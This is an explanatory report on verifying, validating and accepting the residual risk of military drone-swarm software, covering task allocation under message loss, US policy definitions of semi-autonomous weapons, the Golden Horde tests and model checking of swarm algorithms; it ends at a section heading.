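# Verifying and validating military swarm software, and the missing standard for acceptable risk

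## How swarm software works and what it means to verify and validate it

A military swarm is a set of drones or munitions that coordinate through software and that people command as a group. An operator gives the group a task, such as searching a stretch of coast or striking a set of radars, and the software determines what each vehicle does and how the others adjust when one drops out. Before a military uses a swarm, engineers have to gather evidence that the software behaves as it should, which is called verification and validation (V&V), and an official has to accept the remaining risk of harm. V&V is harder for a swarm than for a single missile, largely because interactions produce group-level patterns, called emergent behaviour, that are hard to predict by reading one vehicle's code.

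### The layers of swarm software

The lowest layer of the software flies a single vehicle. Many times a second, an autopilot estimates position, speed and attitude from its sensors, compares the estimate with the intended path, and moves the control surfaces to correct the difference. Any guided bomb or hobby drone has something similar, and test engineers know this layer well.

The next layer up is data sharing. Each vehicle broadcasts its position, its condition and what its sensors have detected by radio, and merges the messages it receives into its own picture of the situation. A decentralised swarm has no master copy of this picture, and each vehicle's version is only as current as the last message it received, so under jamming two neighbouring vehicles may work from different information.

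Task allocation uses that picture to decide who does what. In its simplest form this is a textbook problem. Let cᵢⱼ be the cost of sending vehicle i to target j (flight time, say), and let xᵢⱼ equal 1 if vehicle i takes target j and 0 if it does not. The software looks for the values of x that minimise

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

while giving each vehicle at most one target and each target the number of vehicles that the planner asked for. Ten vehicles and ten targets, one apiece, allow 10! or 3,628,800 assignments, though standard algorithms find the best one without trying them all. The costs, however, come from the data layer. If every vehicle solves the problem for itself on a slightly different picture, each may get the correct answer to a slightly different question.

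The top layer holds the group's tactics. *Mission-Based Architecture for Swarm Composability* (Giles, 2018), a dissertation from the US Naval Postgraduate School, breaks a mission into phases, phases into tactics, tactics into plays and plays into algorithms. It lists sixteen tactics, including evasive search, communication relay, harass, divide, amass and egress (leaving the area). Giles applied the scheme to a fight between two swarms, intercepting smugglers at sea and disaster relief. She writes that most earlier design methods worked up from the behaviour of the individual vehicle. Working down from the mission probably suits testers better, because it gives each level a stated purpose they can test against.

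Designers can implement decisions in any of these layers in different ways, and their choice greatly affects testing. With fixed rules, a programmer writes down conditions and responses, such as "if the battery falls below 20 per cent, go home". Reviewers can read the rules and, if there are few enough, work through every combination. With optimisation, the programmer writes down a goal, like the sum above, and the software searches for the action that scores best. Reviewers may be able to prove that the search finds the best score, but they will find it much harder to foresee what the swarm will do. A badly chosen goal produces bad behaviour even when the code has no errors.

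A learned policy is a function, normally a neural network, whose parameters a training procedure has tuned on examples or simulated missions. It has no written rules for reviewers to read. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists this among the main difficulties, because the performance of black-box components is unknown in any untested scenario. The guidebook also counts complex programmed rules as artificial intelligence, alongside machine learning. That seems right for testing purposes, since a few hundred interacting rules can also surprise the people who wrote them.

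### Play calling in Golden Horde

Golden Horde, a US Air Force research programme, shows how designers can constrain the top layer. Its engineers added radios and collaborative software to the Small Diameter Bomb, an existing guided bomb, so that several bombs could share data in flight and coordinate their attack. *Golden Horde Colosseum*, the Air Force Research Laboratory's fact sheet on the programme, describes the method as "play calling". A play is an established collaborative behaviour that the swarm switches on or off when predefined conditions hold, and a playbook is a collection of plays. The comparison is with American football, where every player knows his own role and everyone else's, and a team can switch plays just before the snap if it changes its reading of the opponent's intent.

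Planners load the playbook before the mission, as Janes reported, and the weapons choose from it in flight. The Air Force wanted them, for instance, to re-form and reprioritise their targets after losing some of the group. In a made-up example, six bombs fly towards three targets. The default play sends two bombs to each target, timed to arrive together. If the shared data show that the group has heard from four bombs or fewer in the last five seconds, the bombs switch to a second play, which concentrates the survivors on the most important target. No human has to approve the switch, because the planners approved both plays and the trigger beforehand.

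The software may execute only plays from an approved list, according to an Air Force announcement quoted in The National Interest's *Golden Horde*. It may go after only targets that a human operator selected during mission planning, and it may not take any action that its Rules of Engagement forbid. In ordinary military usage, rules of engagement are orders to people about when they may use force. Here, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, they are instructions loaded into the weapons before launch that identify the acceptable options and specify what should happen if the weapons find none. Somebody therefore has to translate a commander's intentions into conditions that a computer can check, and a mistake in that translation will affect the strike even if all the code works properly.

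The playbook fixes the set of behaviours, which helps testers, but leaves their order and timing open. The autonomy software descends from Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. AFCEA describes the software's plays as preprogrammed actions that the weapons can change or re-rank depending on the surroundings and the mission parameters. Suppose a playbook has six plays and a mission has ten moments at which any of the six could be running. There are then 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible sequences. Testers can examine six plays thoroughly, but they cannot fly 60 million missions, and most of the sequences will also vary in where the vehicles were and which messages were lost.

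The Air Force never fielded Golden Horde. After the flight demonstrations, it decided against an acquisition track, as Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported, and kept the work as a source of ideas for later weapons. The program remains a useful example because the Air Force has publicly described Golden Horde's tactical limits.

### Verification, validation and residual risk

Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need under realistic conditions. An engineer can do much of the verification at a desk by comparing the code with the specification, but validation requires some contact with the users and with the weather, terrain and enemy they expect to face.

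Swarm software can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the specification requires that if a munition stays silent for five seconds, the others treat it as destroyed and reassign its target. Programmers implement this exactly, and the software reassigns the target on time in every test, so it passes verification. Then an enemy jams the radios. All the munitions are intact, but none can hear the others, so each acts as the sole survivor and heads for the most important target. The other targets go untouched. The software meets its specification but fails validation, because its users wanted every target covered. Checking the code against the specification could not have exposed the fault, because the fault was in the specification, which wrongly equated silence with destruction.

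US policy counts such a case as a failure. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons, defines failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". The causes it lists include coding errors, but also jamming, decoys, human error and unanticipated battlefield situations, so a swarm can fail even if its code is perfect.

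Verification is only as good as the specification, and specifications for autonomous systems tend to be poor. In the Department of Defense guidebook, officials complain of behavioural requirements that are too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. They presumably mean requirements such as "The swarm shall respond appropriately to losses", which a tester cannot verify because no observation would clearly contradict it. The problem is worse for learned policies, because developers often turn to learning when they cannot write down the desired behaviour.

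Some risk of harm always remains after design measures and testing. This is called residual risk, and someone must accept it before use. Risk combines how severe a mishap would be with how likely it is. Testing helps people judge the size of the risk, but lowers it only if they fix the problems they find. The directive allows for some residual risk. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, but the definition gives no number for what is acceptable.

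Autonomy also changes who has to deal with that remainder. A pilot who notices something odd can break off an attack, and so catches faults that the designers missed. According to the guidebook, when no human has continuous control, safety responsibility and risk shift from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. They have to find the faults a pilot would have noticed during the attack before the system is used.

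### Two official meanings of "semi-autonomous"

The Air Force calls Golden Horde weapons semi-autonomous, a word with two official senses in American military documents. One concerns who chooses the target, and the other whether anything can stop the software in time. A reader who confuses them will misjudge what an approval covers.

In the weapons-policy sense, which comes from the Department of Defense directive, a weapon system is semi-autonomous if, once activated, it is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft, rather than a class, such as a model of tank. A semi-autonomous weapon may still track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in. A weapon system that can select and engage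 targets without further intervention by an operator is autonomous, even if a supervisor can override it.

The phrase "specific target group" matters most for a swarm, and its limits are unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. This legal question also affects V&V, because a tester needs the answer before marking each simulated engagement as right or wrong.

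The definition also depends on intended use, so two identical swarms can fall into different classes. Just Security points to the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which by some measures could run a whole mission alone, but which operators have reportedly used with a human approving each engagement. The Air Force has also used the term "semi-autonomous" somewhat inconsistently. Its fact sheet ties the term to humans selecting the targets, as the directive does, while the announcement in The National Interest ties it to predefined rules and an approved list of plays. A weapon could pass the second test but not the first, because an approved play could be "find and attack any air-defence radar", which would let the weapon choose its own targets.

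These definitions may change soon. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but no new edition had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting.

The other sense of "semi-autonomous" comes from Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's system-safety standard, which the directive itself invokes for the safety of weapon software. Under that standard, software is semi-autonomous if it controls a hazardous function but leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene before harm results, regardless of who picked the target.

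A swarm's classification can differ between weapons policy and the safety standard. For example, an operator might mark a particular column of trucks and launch twelve small munitions running the same software. In the last two seconds, the software assigns aim points and steers each munition in, too quickly for a separate mechanism to detect a wrong aim point and abort. The swarm is a semi-autonomous weapon system under weapons policy because the operator selected the group, but its steering software is not semi-autonomous under the safety standard because it leaves no time for a safeguard.

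If the same twelve vehicles carried cameras instead of warheads and flew over a training area, the weapons directive would not apply, because it excludes unarmed platforms. The flight software could still cause a vehicle to fall on someone, but it would now fit the safety standard's semi-autonomous category, because an independent unit on each vehicle could cut the motor well before a stray vehicle reached the boundary.

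### The order in which evidence arrives

Developers usually gather evidence in order of rising cost and realism, starting with analysis. Reviewers look for gaps in the specification, list the hazards and, for small enough parts of the software, prove mathematically that certain bad states cannot occur. Analysis needs no aircraft and can cover every case within the model's assumptions, but it does not cover anything the model leaves out.

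Engineers then test the software in simulation. Software-in-the-loop simulation runs the real swarm code in a simulated world, and hardware-in-the-loop simulation does this on the real electronics, which adds the timing and processing limits of the actual computer. Engineers can repeat a mission thousands of times and vary the wind, losses and jamming, but they learn only how the software copes with the simulated world.

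The next stage uses surrogate vehicles, which are cheap, recoverable aircraft that carry the swarm software in place of the operational platform. They are useful for testing bomb software because a bomb can fly only once. Sprague (2021), in *AFRL, Defense Innovation Unit launch new phase of Golden Horde Vanguard program*, describes a development pipeline that runs through software, hardware-in-the-loop and surrogate drones. The Air Force Research Laboratory places the surrogate stage before integration and testing on operational platforms. Surrogates test the software with real radios and in real weather, but they may fly more slowly than the weapon and turn differently, so some of the results apply only to the surrogate.

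Range tests fly the operational vehicles over controlled ground. They provide the most realistic evidence short of combat, but they are also the scarcest source of it, and a programme may get only a handful. To learn more from each one, testers use live, virtual and constructive testing, in which real vehicles share an exercise with human-operated simulators and computer-generated forces.

In practice, engineers repeat these steps. They return to the simulator when a range test produces an unexpected result, and they must reconsider questions that earlier tests had settled when the software changes. Under the directive, a change in how a weapon moves between its operating states may require repeating operational testing of the whole system. Adding a play to a playbook or altering a trigger looks very much like such a change.

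The last step is to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The engineers list the remaining hazards, how bad each could be and how likely they believe it is. An official with authority over that level of risk then either signs to accept it or sends the system back.

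## Why correct individual vehicles do not guarantee a correct swarm

A swarm can fail through its messages and timing even when every vehicle in it does exactly what its program requires. Engineers therefore can't test one drone thoroughly, copy its software into fifty more and treat the group as tested. This makes the job harder for the official who has to sign for the swarm's remaining risk, because evidence about one vehicle doesn't carry over to the group.

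### Patterns that nobody programmed

A wolf hunt is a common illustration of emergent behaviour. In *Swarm Engineering*, an article from SPIE, the international society for optics and photonics, John Sauter of the company SoarTech describes a hunt in which each wolf follows two rules, to move towards the moose and to move away from other wolves. As the wolves close in, they spread into a circle and surround the moose. Neither rule specifies a circle, so someone reading one wolf's program would have to work through the whole hunt to learn that the wolves form one.

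The circle is useful, but because no rule specifies it, the same rules can also produce results nobody wants. If the wolves lose sight of each other, they can't apply the rule about keeping apart, and the pack may arrive in a bunch on one side while the moose walks off on the other, even though every wolf has obeyed its program. According to the SPIE article, engineers have no reliable way to guarantee the behaviour of a whole swarm by directing individual drones.

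Radio congestion is probably a more common example. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, flew eight small quadrotors outdoors. About twice a second, each drone broadcast a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, and it braked if a box it received overlapped its own. Based on processor speed alone, they calculated that the method could handle 3,968 drones. They expect radio interference to limit the swarm to far fewer, because drones that share a channel disrupt one another's messages. The group could overload the channel even if each drone stayed well within its own broadcasting limit.

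Cautious behavior by individual vehicles can also create problems. In a US Navy exercise in May 2025, drone boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. Stopping is a reasonable default for one boat that rejects its inputs, but the group of idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

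A swarm's emergent behaviour follows from its code, given the state of every vehicle and the arrival time of every message. But each added vehicle multiplies the number of joint states, and testers rarely have a complete record of even one run.

### Two drones and two tasks

For example, two search drones, A and B, might bid for two tasks. A higher bid means the drone is better placed to do the task.

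| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 10 | 6 |
| Drone B | 8 | 7 |

Each drone takes the task it bids highest on, excluding any for which it has received a higher bid. When all messages arrive, A takes task 1 because its bid of 10 beats B's 8. B also bids higher on task 1 than on task 2, but it has received A's bid of 10, so it takes task 2, where its 7 beats A's 6. The drones cover both tasks, and their bids for those tasks total 17, compared with 14 if they swapped.

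Now suppose A's bids never reach B. B has received no bid above its own 8, so it takes task 1. A also takes task 1, as before, and neither drone takes task 2. An engineer who checked either drone's log alone would find that it had followed the rule, and would have to compare the two logs to find the fault.

Losing messages from B to A would have done no harm, since A takes task 1 whether or not it receives them. A tester who blocked only those messages would therefore conclude that the pair tolerates message loss well.

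The rule closely resembles the Consensus-Based Auction Algorithm, one of six task-allocation methods that Lott and Honary compared in simulation in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026). In the full algorithm the robots keep exchanging bids, so B would give up task 1 once A's bid of 10 arrived, and then bid again. This corrects the mistake if the link recovers in time. A search drone would waste some flying, but a munition that has already dived on task 1 cannot bid again.

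Message loss on this scale is realistic. In the outdoor flights, each drone received on average about 60 per cent of the safety messages it should have. If that rate applied to A and B, and each loss were independent, B would miss A's bids 40 per cent of the time if A broadcast them once and 6.4 per cent of the time if A broadcast them three times. Real losses often come in bursts, for example when a drone passes behind a hill, so three misses in a row are more likely than this calculation suggests.

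Better algorithms help only up to a point. In one part of their study, Lott and Honary had four stationary robots use each of five methods to agree on a plan for visiting a set of targets. They called a plan viable if it included every target exactly once, and stable if it then stopped changing. Two of the methods produced viable, stable plans in every ten-target condition, including one in which half the messages were lost. The other three lost stability or viability as communication got worse. Even with perfect communication, only 68 of 100 ten-target scenarios ended with a usable plan from all five methods.

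One of the two robust methods sent no allocation messages in this test. Every robot started with the same list of positions and targets, so each could work out the same allocation alone. That is a good way to avoid depending on the radio, but in the field the vehicles may not have the same list.

### Late messages and differing pictures

A message can also be out of date by the time it arrives. In the second round of the outdoor flights, the slowest message took 2.8 seconds. At the drones' top speed of ten metres a second, the sender could have moved 28 metres by then. Phillips and colleagues had allowed for delay by making each box cover four seconds of possible movement. A late message therefore stayed useful until it expired, a margin that a design broadcasting only current positions would not have had. The drones avoided every collision, even when the ground station deliberately sent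 them all to the same point.

In the first round, two of the eight drones had a much wider spread of delays than the others, although all eight had identical hardware, software and settings. The researchers did not establish why. Testing the radio on one of the six ordinary drones would not have revealed the wider spread in the other two.

Outdated information can cause more trouble when vehicles plan further ahead. In many auction methods, a vehicle claims a list, or bundle, of future tasks. *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026) describes how vehicles build these lists without communicating, so the lists often overlap until messages resolve the conflicts. The method can still find solutions when vehicles have different information. But *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*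 (2026) reports that dropped messages can leave more outdated claims unresolved when bundles are longer. For example, a drone may keep avoiding a task that a teammate gave up a minute ago. The effect varies by method, and one in which vehicles predict their teammates' plans still benefited from planning further ahead.

Vehicles can also disagree when every message arrives promptly, because each one measures the world from its own position and with its own errors. Suppose a drone's compass is off by two degrees and it spots a truck 500 metres away. It will place the truck about 17 metres from its true position. A second drone with a different error reports the same truck somewhere else, and the swarm may send munitions after two trucks when there is only one. Designers can have the software merge sightings that are close together, but it may then treat two real trucks as one.

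*Transforming the Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), a paper from the US National Security Agency, lists these differing frames of reference and variable network delays among the obstacles to testing. It adds that testers cannot repeat a field test under the same noise, timing and delays, so they may see a failure once and never reproduce it. Kohler reports in *TPS, NATO partner to guide human-drone swarm interaction* that the US Air Force Test Pilot School also treats a swarm's responses as nondeterministic, and so tests the operator and the swarm as one unit.

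### Vehicles that drop out

Suppose A and B have divided the tasks correctly, and B then crashes on its way to task 2. A finishes task 1 and looks for another task. Its records still contain B's bid of 7 for task 2, which is higher than its own bid of 6, so it still leaves task 2 to B.

The usual fix is a timeout, after which the software deletes a silent vehicle's bids. A short timeout makes the survivors treat vehicles that are only out of contact as destroyed, as the jammed munitions did in the earlier example, while a long one leaves tasks assigned to destroyed vehicles. No setting is right for both cases, because silence alone is not enough to distinguish a destroyed vehicle from one that is out of contact.

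Many vehicles fail only partly. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) adapts a civil-aviation safety method to trace such faults from one drone to the group. An onboard monitor detects a weak motor, for example, and passes a simple health status to the swarm logic, which can then plan around the damaged drone. This helps only if the monitor detects the fault and its report reaches the other drones soon enough. In a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled and a second, from a different manufacturer, ran into it and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported.

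A swarm's makeup also changes when its vehicles receive software updates at different times. The National Security Agency paper predicts, for example, that some vehicles will gain encryption before others, which could disrupt the synchronisation of shared data. A test of twelve vehicles running the same software is therefore weak evidence of how a swarm will behave when six run the old version and six run the new one.

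### Enemies and learned components

An enemy, unlike terrain or weather, will look for a swarm's weak points. In the two-drone example, an enemy could forge bids of 11 for task 1 and 8 for task 2. Both drones would then be outbid on both tasks, so neither would take one. The enemy could do this without damaging a drone or altering its code.

Message authentication would stop that trick, but not an enemy jamming the most important link. Lott and Honary modelled random losses, bursts of loss and fading with distance. These are reasonable models of a bad radio environment, but none includes an enemy who chooses the most damaging message to block. Average performance under random loss therefore gives limited reassurance about how the swarm would perform against an opponent who has watched it before. The Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems acknowledges that enemies may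 disrupt, deny or deceive datalinks, and that few proven techniques exist for testing a system's own ability to diagnose and limit such attacks.

An enemy can also exploit learned components. According to the guidebook, small but clever changes to the inputs can make these components produce output that makes no sense, and there may be no operator to notice. In a swarm, the vehicle that makes the mistake can then broadcast it to the others as fact.

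Some systems also keep learning after delivery, though the guidebook says this is not yet widespread. It gives the example of a ground vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, including safe brown ground. Test results for such a system describe only how it behaved when it was tested. If twelve identical vehicles each learned from their own missions, they would gradually come to behave differently, and each would have to work with eleven others that no longer behaved as they did in testing. Freezing the software before deployment prevents this drift, but leaves any flaw from training in every copy.

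### What "the swarm behaves correctly" has to specify

Before testing starts, someone has to write down what the swarm should do, and reasonable people may write different things. Lott and Honary use two standards in the same paper. In their planning study, a plan that gives one target to two robots is not viable. In their mission study, a run ends when the robots have visited every target, and a duplicate visit counts only as wasted work. A and B's mistake would fail the first standard but pass the second if one of them eventually did task 2.

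"The swarm shall search both areas" is therefore not enough. A testable requirement needs something to measure, a time limit, the conditions under which it applies and how often the swarm must succeed. Let n₁(t) and n₂(t) be the number of drones assigned to task 1 and task 2 at time t. With invented figures, the requirement might be:

P(n₁(t) = 1 and n₂(t) = 1 from t = 10 seconds until the search ends) ≥ 0.99,

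provided that both drones are working and each message has at least an 80 per cent chance of arriving. When A's bids go missing, n₁ is 2 and n₂ is 0, and a tester can record a failure. The specification also needs a clause for when those conditions do not hold, such as "if only one drone remains, it shall take task 1 first".

Neither drone can measure n₁ reliably. Each has only its own estimate, and in the failure both estimates are wrong. Testers need outside records from every vehicle on a common clock, which is why the National Security Agency paper proposes a shared ledger that preserves the order of events across the group. Choosing the 0.99 is a different problem, because somebody has to decide how many failures are tolerable, and analysis cannot determine that.

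Few specifications for autonomous systems get this far. The Department of Defense guidebook says that requirements for hardware, power and communications are manageable, but that those for autonomous behaviour often are not. This is partly because nobody writing the requirements knows the details of every future scenario. Traditional plans for using a system also leave out many assumptions because people can be relied on to fill them in, but software needs them stated.

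The guidebook gives the example of a robot arm that must avoid objects while picking up a tool. Engineers may write too much, requiring that the arm "shall not contact objects" and also that it "shall grasp the tool", although the tool is an object. If they list the objects to avoid instead, an unlisted object will eventually enter the workspace. Engineers may also write too little, removing each statement about behaviour as untestable or not specific enough until only a high-level goal remains and the designer cannot tell what the autonomy has to do. Both mistakes are easy to make in swarm requirements. For example, "keep fifty metres apart" conflicts with "converge on the target", and "coordinate effectively" is so vague that it hardly rules anything out.

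### How AERoS turns a hazard into numbers

In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe a process from the universities of Bristol and York that covers the safety of emergent behaviour in robot swarms. They developed it partly because the robot safety standards they reviewed deal with individual robots and do not cover hazards that arise at swarm level. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data management, designing the behaviour, verification and deployment. Their case study is a public cloakroom where small robots collect, store and return people's jackets.

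One hazard is that the robots block an important path. The team first traces how a fault in one robot could spread through its neighbours to the whole swarm and cause this. They then choose two measurements that would reveal the hazard, the number of robots that have stopped and how long they have been still, and set limits on both. At any time, fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery site, where "stationary" means still for more than ten seconds. Every robot outside the site must also move at least once every 100 seconds.

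Since some robots in a large group will usually be faulty, the process requires separate limits for normal operation, operation with faults and the worst case. For example, if communication fails completely in 10 per cent of the swarm, the number of stationary robots must rise by less than 10 per cent. A specialist in safety-critical systems reviewed the requirements, and the team checked nearly all of them in a simulation of their four-by-four-metre laboratory. For verification, they suggest a probabilistic model of how long robots remain stationary, and physical or simulated tests for faults that are hard to model mathematically, such as a bad wheel.

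Unlike "the robots shall not obstruct people", these requirements can be tested, but they leave gaps. In a swarm of 100 robots, nine could stop in the same doorway without breaking the 10 per cent limit. Each would have to move under the 100-second rule, but 100 seconds is a long time if people are trying to get out. The limit on faults is also ambiguous. If five robots are normally stationary, a rise of less than 10 per cent does not allow even one more, so the intended limit may be ten percentage points.

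Abeywickrama and colleagues say they based their limits on the hazards, the available measurements and what was realistic for the system. They do not derive the 10 per cent figure from a judgement about how much harm to the public is acceptable. They also exclude robots that learn and give no worked example of the entire process. For a military swarm, AERoS could provide the form of a requirement, such as "fewer than x per cent of targets shall go unassigned for more than y seconds when z per cent of the vehicles have lost contact", but someone else would have to set the values of x, y and z.

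Even a precise requirement does not specify which conditions to test. The Department of Defense guidebook distinguishes the realism of each test from the number and variety of tests, and warns that repeating one set of conditions reveals little about the others. Weather, terrain, bystanders, enemies and teammates all vary. Ten factors with ten settings each give ten billion combinations, and the guidebook estimates that the total could easily be in the billions or trillions.

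Programmers often measure testing by code coverage, the share of a program's lines that have run during tests. The guidebook calls coverage important for software components, but says it does not necessarily show that testing of the whole system is adequate. In the two-drone example, when all messages arrive, A runs the instruction to take a task, and B runs the instruction to move on after finding a higher bid. One successful test therefore runs every part of the rule, yet the same code produces the failure when the drones receive a different set of messages.

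### What a fixed playbook removes

Playbooks address part of this problem. Golden Horde's planners fixed the plays, triggers and targets before launch, so reviewers could rule out any tactic or target that was not on the list. Unlike a system that learns in the field, a fixed playbook also does not drift.

But the vehicles still have to agree on which play they are in. In the earlier example of six bombs and three targets, suppose three bombs pass behind a ridge, miss some messages and switch to concentrating on the most important target, while the other three continue with the original play. If both bombs assigned to the second target are among those that switched, no bomb attacks it. Six bombs can be divided between two plays in 2⁶ = 64 ways. The planners approved the two in which all six bombs follow the same play, and may never have considered the other 62.

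Requiring the bombs to confirm each switch makes a split less likely but cannot rule it out. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem. If any message may be lost, no fixed number of confirmations can make both sides certain that they will act together, because the sender of the last message never knows whether it arrived. Task allocation within a play can also go wrong. A and B could both have been following an approved play called "search two areas" when they left the second area empty.

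A safe behaviour can also become dangerous if it starts at the wrong time. Katrina Manson describes a case from June 2025 in an extract from her book *Project Maven*, reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). A support vessel was towing a drone boat out to sea for a test in California, with the drone's autonomy supposedly off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that removed the safety lock, and the autonomy came on. The software required the boat to stay 80 metres from all other objects, which is a sensible rule in open water, but those objects now included the vessel towing it. The drone sped off, swerved back and forth and capsized the support vessel, throwing its captain into the water.

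Golden Horde's first flight failed at a different point. According to the laboratory's own account (AFRL, 2021), an F-16 released two bombs in December 2020, and they detected a GPS jammer. Following their preloaded rules, the bombs determined that the jammer was not the highest priority and together identified the two targets that were. A wrong software load kept the new commands from reaching the navigation system, so the bombs hit a failsafe location instead. The laboratory's commander, Pringle, explained in Defense News' *US Air Force’s ‘Golden Horde’ swarming munitions program to get second chance* that the flight software could not accept updates from the autonomy processor.

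That flight partly supports both sides. The bombs fell at the fallback location planners had chosen, as they should in a tightly limited system. But a review of the playbook could not have found the fault, because it lay in the connection between the targeting software and the steering software. The engineers fixed it, and in the third and final test six bombs guided successfully to their targets and accepted an update in flight, according to Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight*.

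An enemy who sees fixed plays often enough can learn what triggers them. If the bombs concentrate on one target whenever they lose contact, a few seconds of jamming may be enough to protect the other targets. The guidebook suggests that systems able to learn in the field could have significant advantages over static ones that respond predictably to the enemy.

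## Proving properties before flight and enforcing them in flight

A tester who blocked only B's messages in the two-drone example would have missed the fault. Model checking makes such oversights less likely. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the swarm and a property it should have, and a program checks the property in every run the model allows. The result applies to the model, which may differ from the real swarm. Some designers therefore add runtime assurance, a small monitor that overrides the main software in flight when a vehicle comes too close to a safety limit.

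### How model checking works

A model consists of states and the steps between them. For drones A and B, a state records which bids have arrived and which task each drone has taken. From the starting state, each drone's bids either reach the other drone or get lost. Each drone then picks a task by the rule, so the model has four possible runs.

The engineer writes the property in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with extra symbols for time. G means "at every moment from now on", and F means "now or at some later moment". For A and B, the property might be

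G (chosen → (n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 1)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of drones on task 1 and task 2. Read aloud, this is "at every moment, if both drones have chosen, each task has exactly one drone".

The program, called a model checker, follows all four runs. The two in which A's bids get lost violate the formula. The checker prints one of these as a counterexample: A sends its bids, the bids get lost, A takes task 1, B takes task 1. An engineer can read this and see what went wrong. If the search ends without a counterexample, the property holds in every run of the model, including runs that nobody would have thought to test.

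*Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) applied the method to the alpha algorithm, which keeps a group of robots together. Other researchers had already tried the algorithm on real robots. Each robot drives forward until the number of robots within its radio range falls below a threshold, then turns round. When it regains contact, it turns in a random direction so that the swarm doesn't collapse in on itself. Dixon and colleagues put the robots on a grid whose edges wrap round, gave each a radio range of one square and set the threshold at one neighbour. They checked the property G F connected for each robot, which means that whenever a robot loses contact, it later regains it.

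The property held for two robots moving in step, and the check took less than a second. It failed for three. In the counterexample, robots 1 and 2 drive north together while robot 3 starts off south and loses contact after one step. Robot 3 turns round, but all three move at the same speed, so it stays two squares behind the nearer robot. Robots 1 and 2 don't react because their contact with each other satisfies the threshold. The printed run has eight states, and the eighth is identical to the third, so the robots can repeat the loop forever without robot 3 regaining contact.

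Neither raising the threshold to two neighbours nor setting the radio range to two squares fixed the problem. The algorithm's designer had already found this weakness and dealt with it in a later version. Model checking found the same flaw, which is decent evidence that the method works, at least on a swarm of three.

### State explosion and counting

The number of joint states in a swarm grows exponentially with the number of drones, a problem engineers call state explosion. Suppose a swarm has 50 drones and each can be in one of six states: searching, tracking, relaying, avoiding, returning or landed. The swarm then has 6⁵⁰ joint states, or about 8 × 10³⁸. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need more than a trillion times the age of the universe to check them all.

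If all 50 drones run the same software, the engineer may care only how many are in each state. One state of the reduced model is then a list of six numbers that add up to 50. There are

55! / (50! × 5!) = 3,478,761

such lists, which a laptop can search. This method is called counting abstraction, and it saves more as the swarm grows.

| Drones | Joint states (6 per drone) | States after counting |
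|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 21 |
| 5 | 7,776 | 252 |
| 10 | 60,466,176 | 3,003 |
| 50 | about 8 × 10³⁸ | 3,478,761 |

The model counts how many drones are in each state but doesn't track which ones, so it can't show that drone 7 in particular is working from an old message. It also leaves out position. Two searching drones a kilometre apart give the same count as two about to collide, and nine stopped robots give the same count whether they are scattered across a hall or blocking one doorway. Adding position, even on a map of only 100 squares, gives each drone 600 possible states instead of six and increases the counted model to about 2 × 10⁷⁵ states.

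Dixon and colleagues kept the robots' positions in their model, which produced so many states that they stopped at three robots. On a five-by-five grid, with four directions and two modes of motion, one robot has 200 possible states, two have 40,000 and three have 8 million. Three robots on an eight-by-eight grid have about 134 million states, and letting them move one at a time in a varying order raises the total to 2.8 billion.

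Symmetry can also reduce the computation needed. If a whole swarm turns right and moves three squares, the robots' positions relative to one another don't change. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2015) therefore describes every robot's position relative to one reference robot. For three robots on a six-by-six grid, this cut the same check from almost ten hours to seven minutes. It also raised the largest grid that could be checked with three robots from eight by eight to sixteen by sixteen.

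With four robots, the full check did not finish within the five-day limit, but the researchers did find a counterexample by restricting where the robots could start. Because a single bad run refutes a property and a proof must cover every run, engineers can often find faults in swarms too large to prove correct. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a 2018 survey, recommends both symmetry and counting for swarms, but neither removes the basic difficulty when positions and individual messages matter.

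### Adding probabilities

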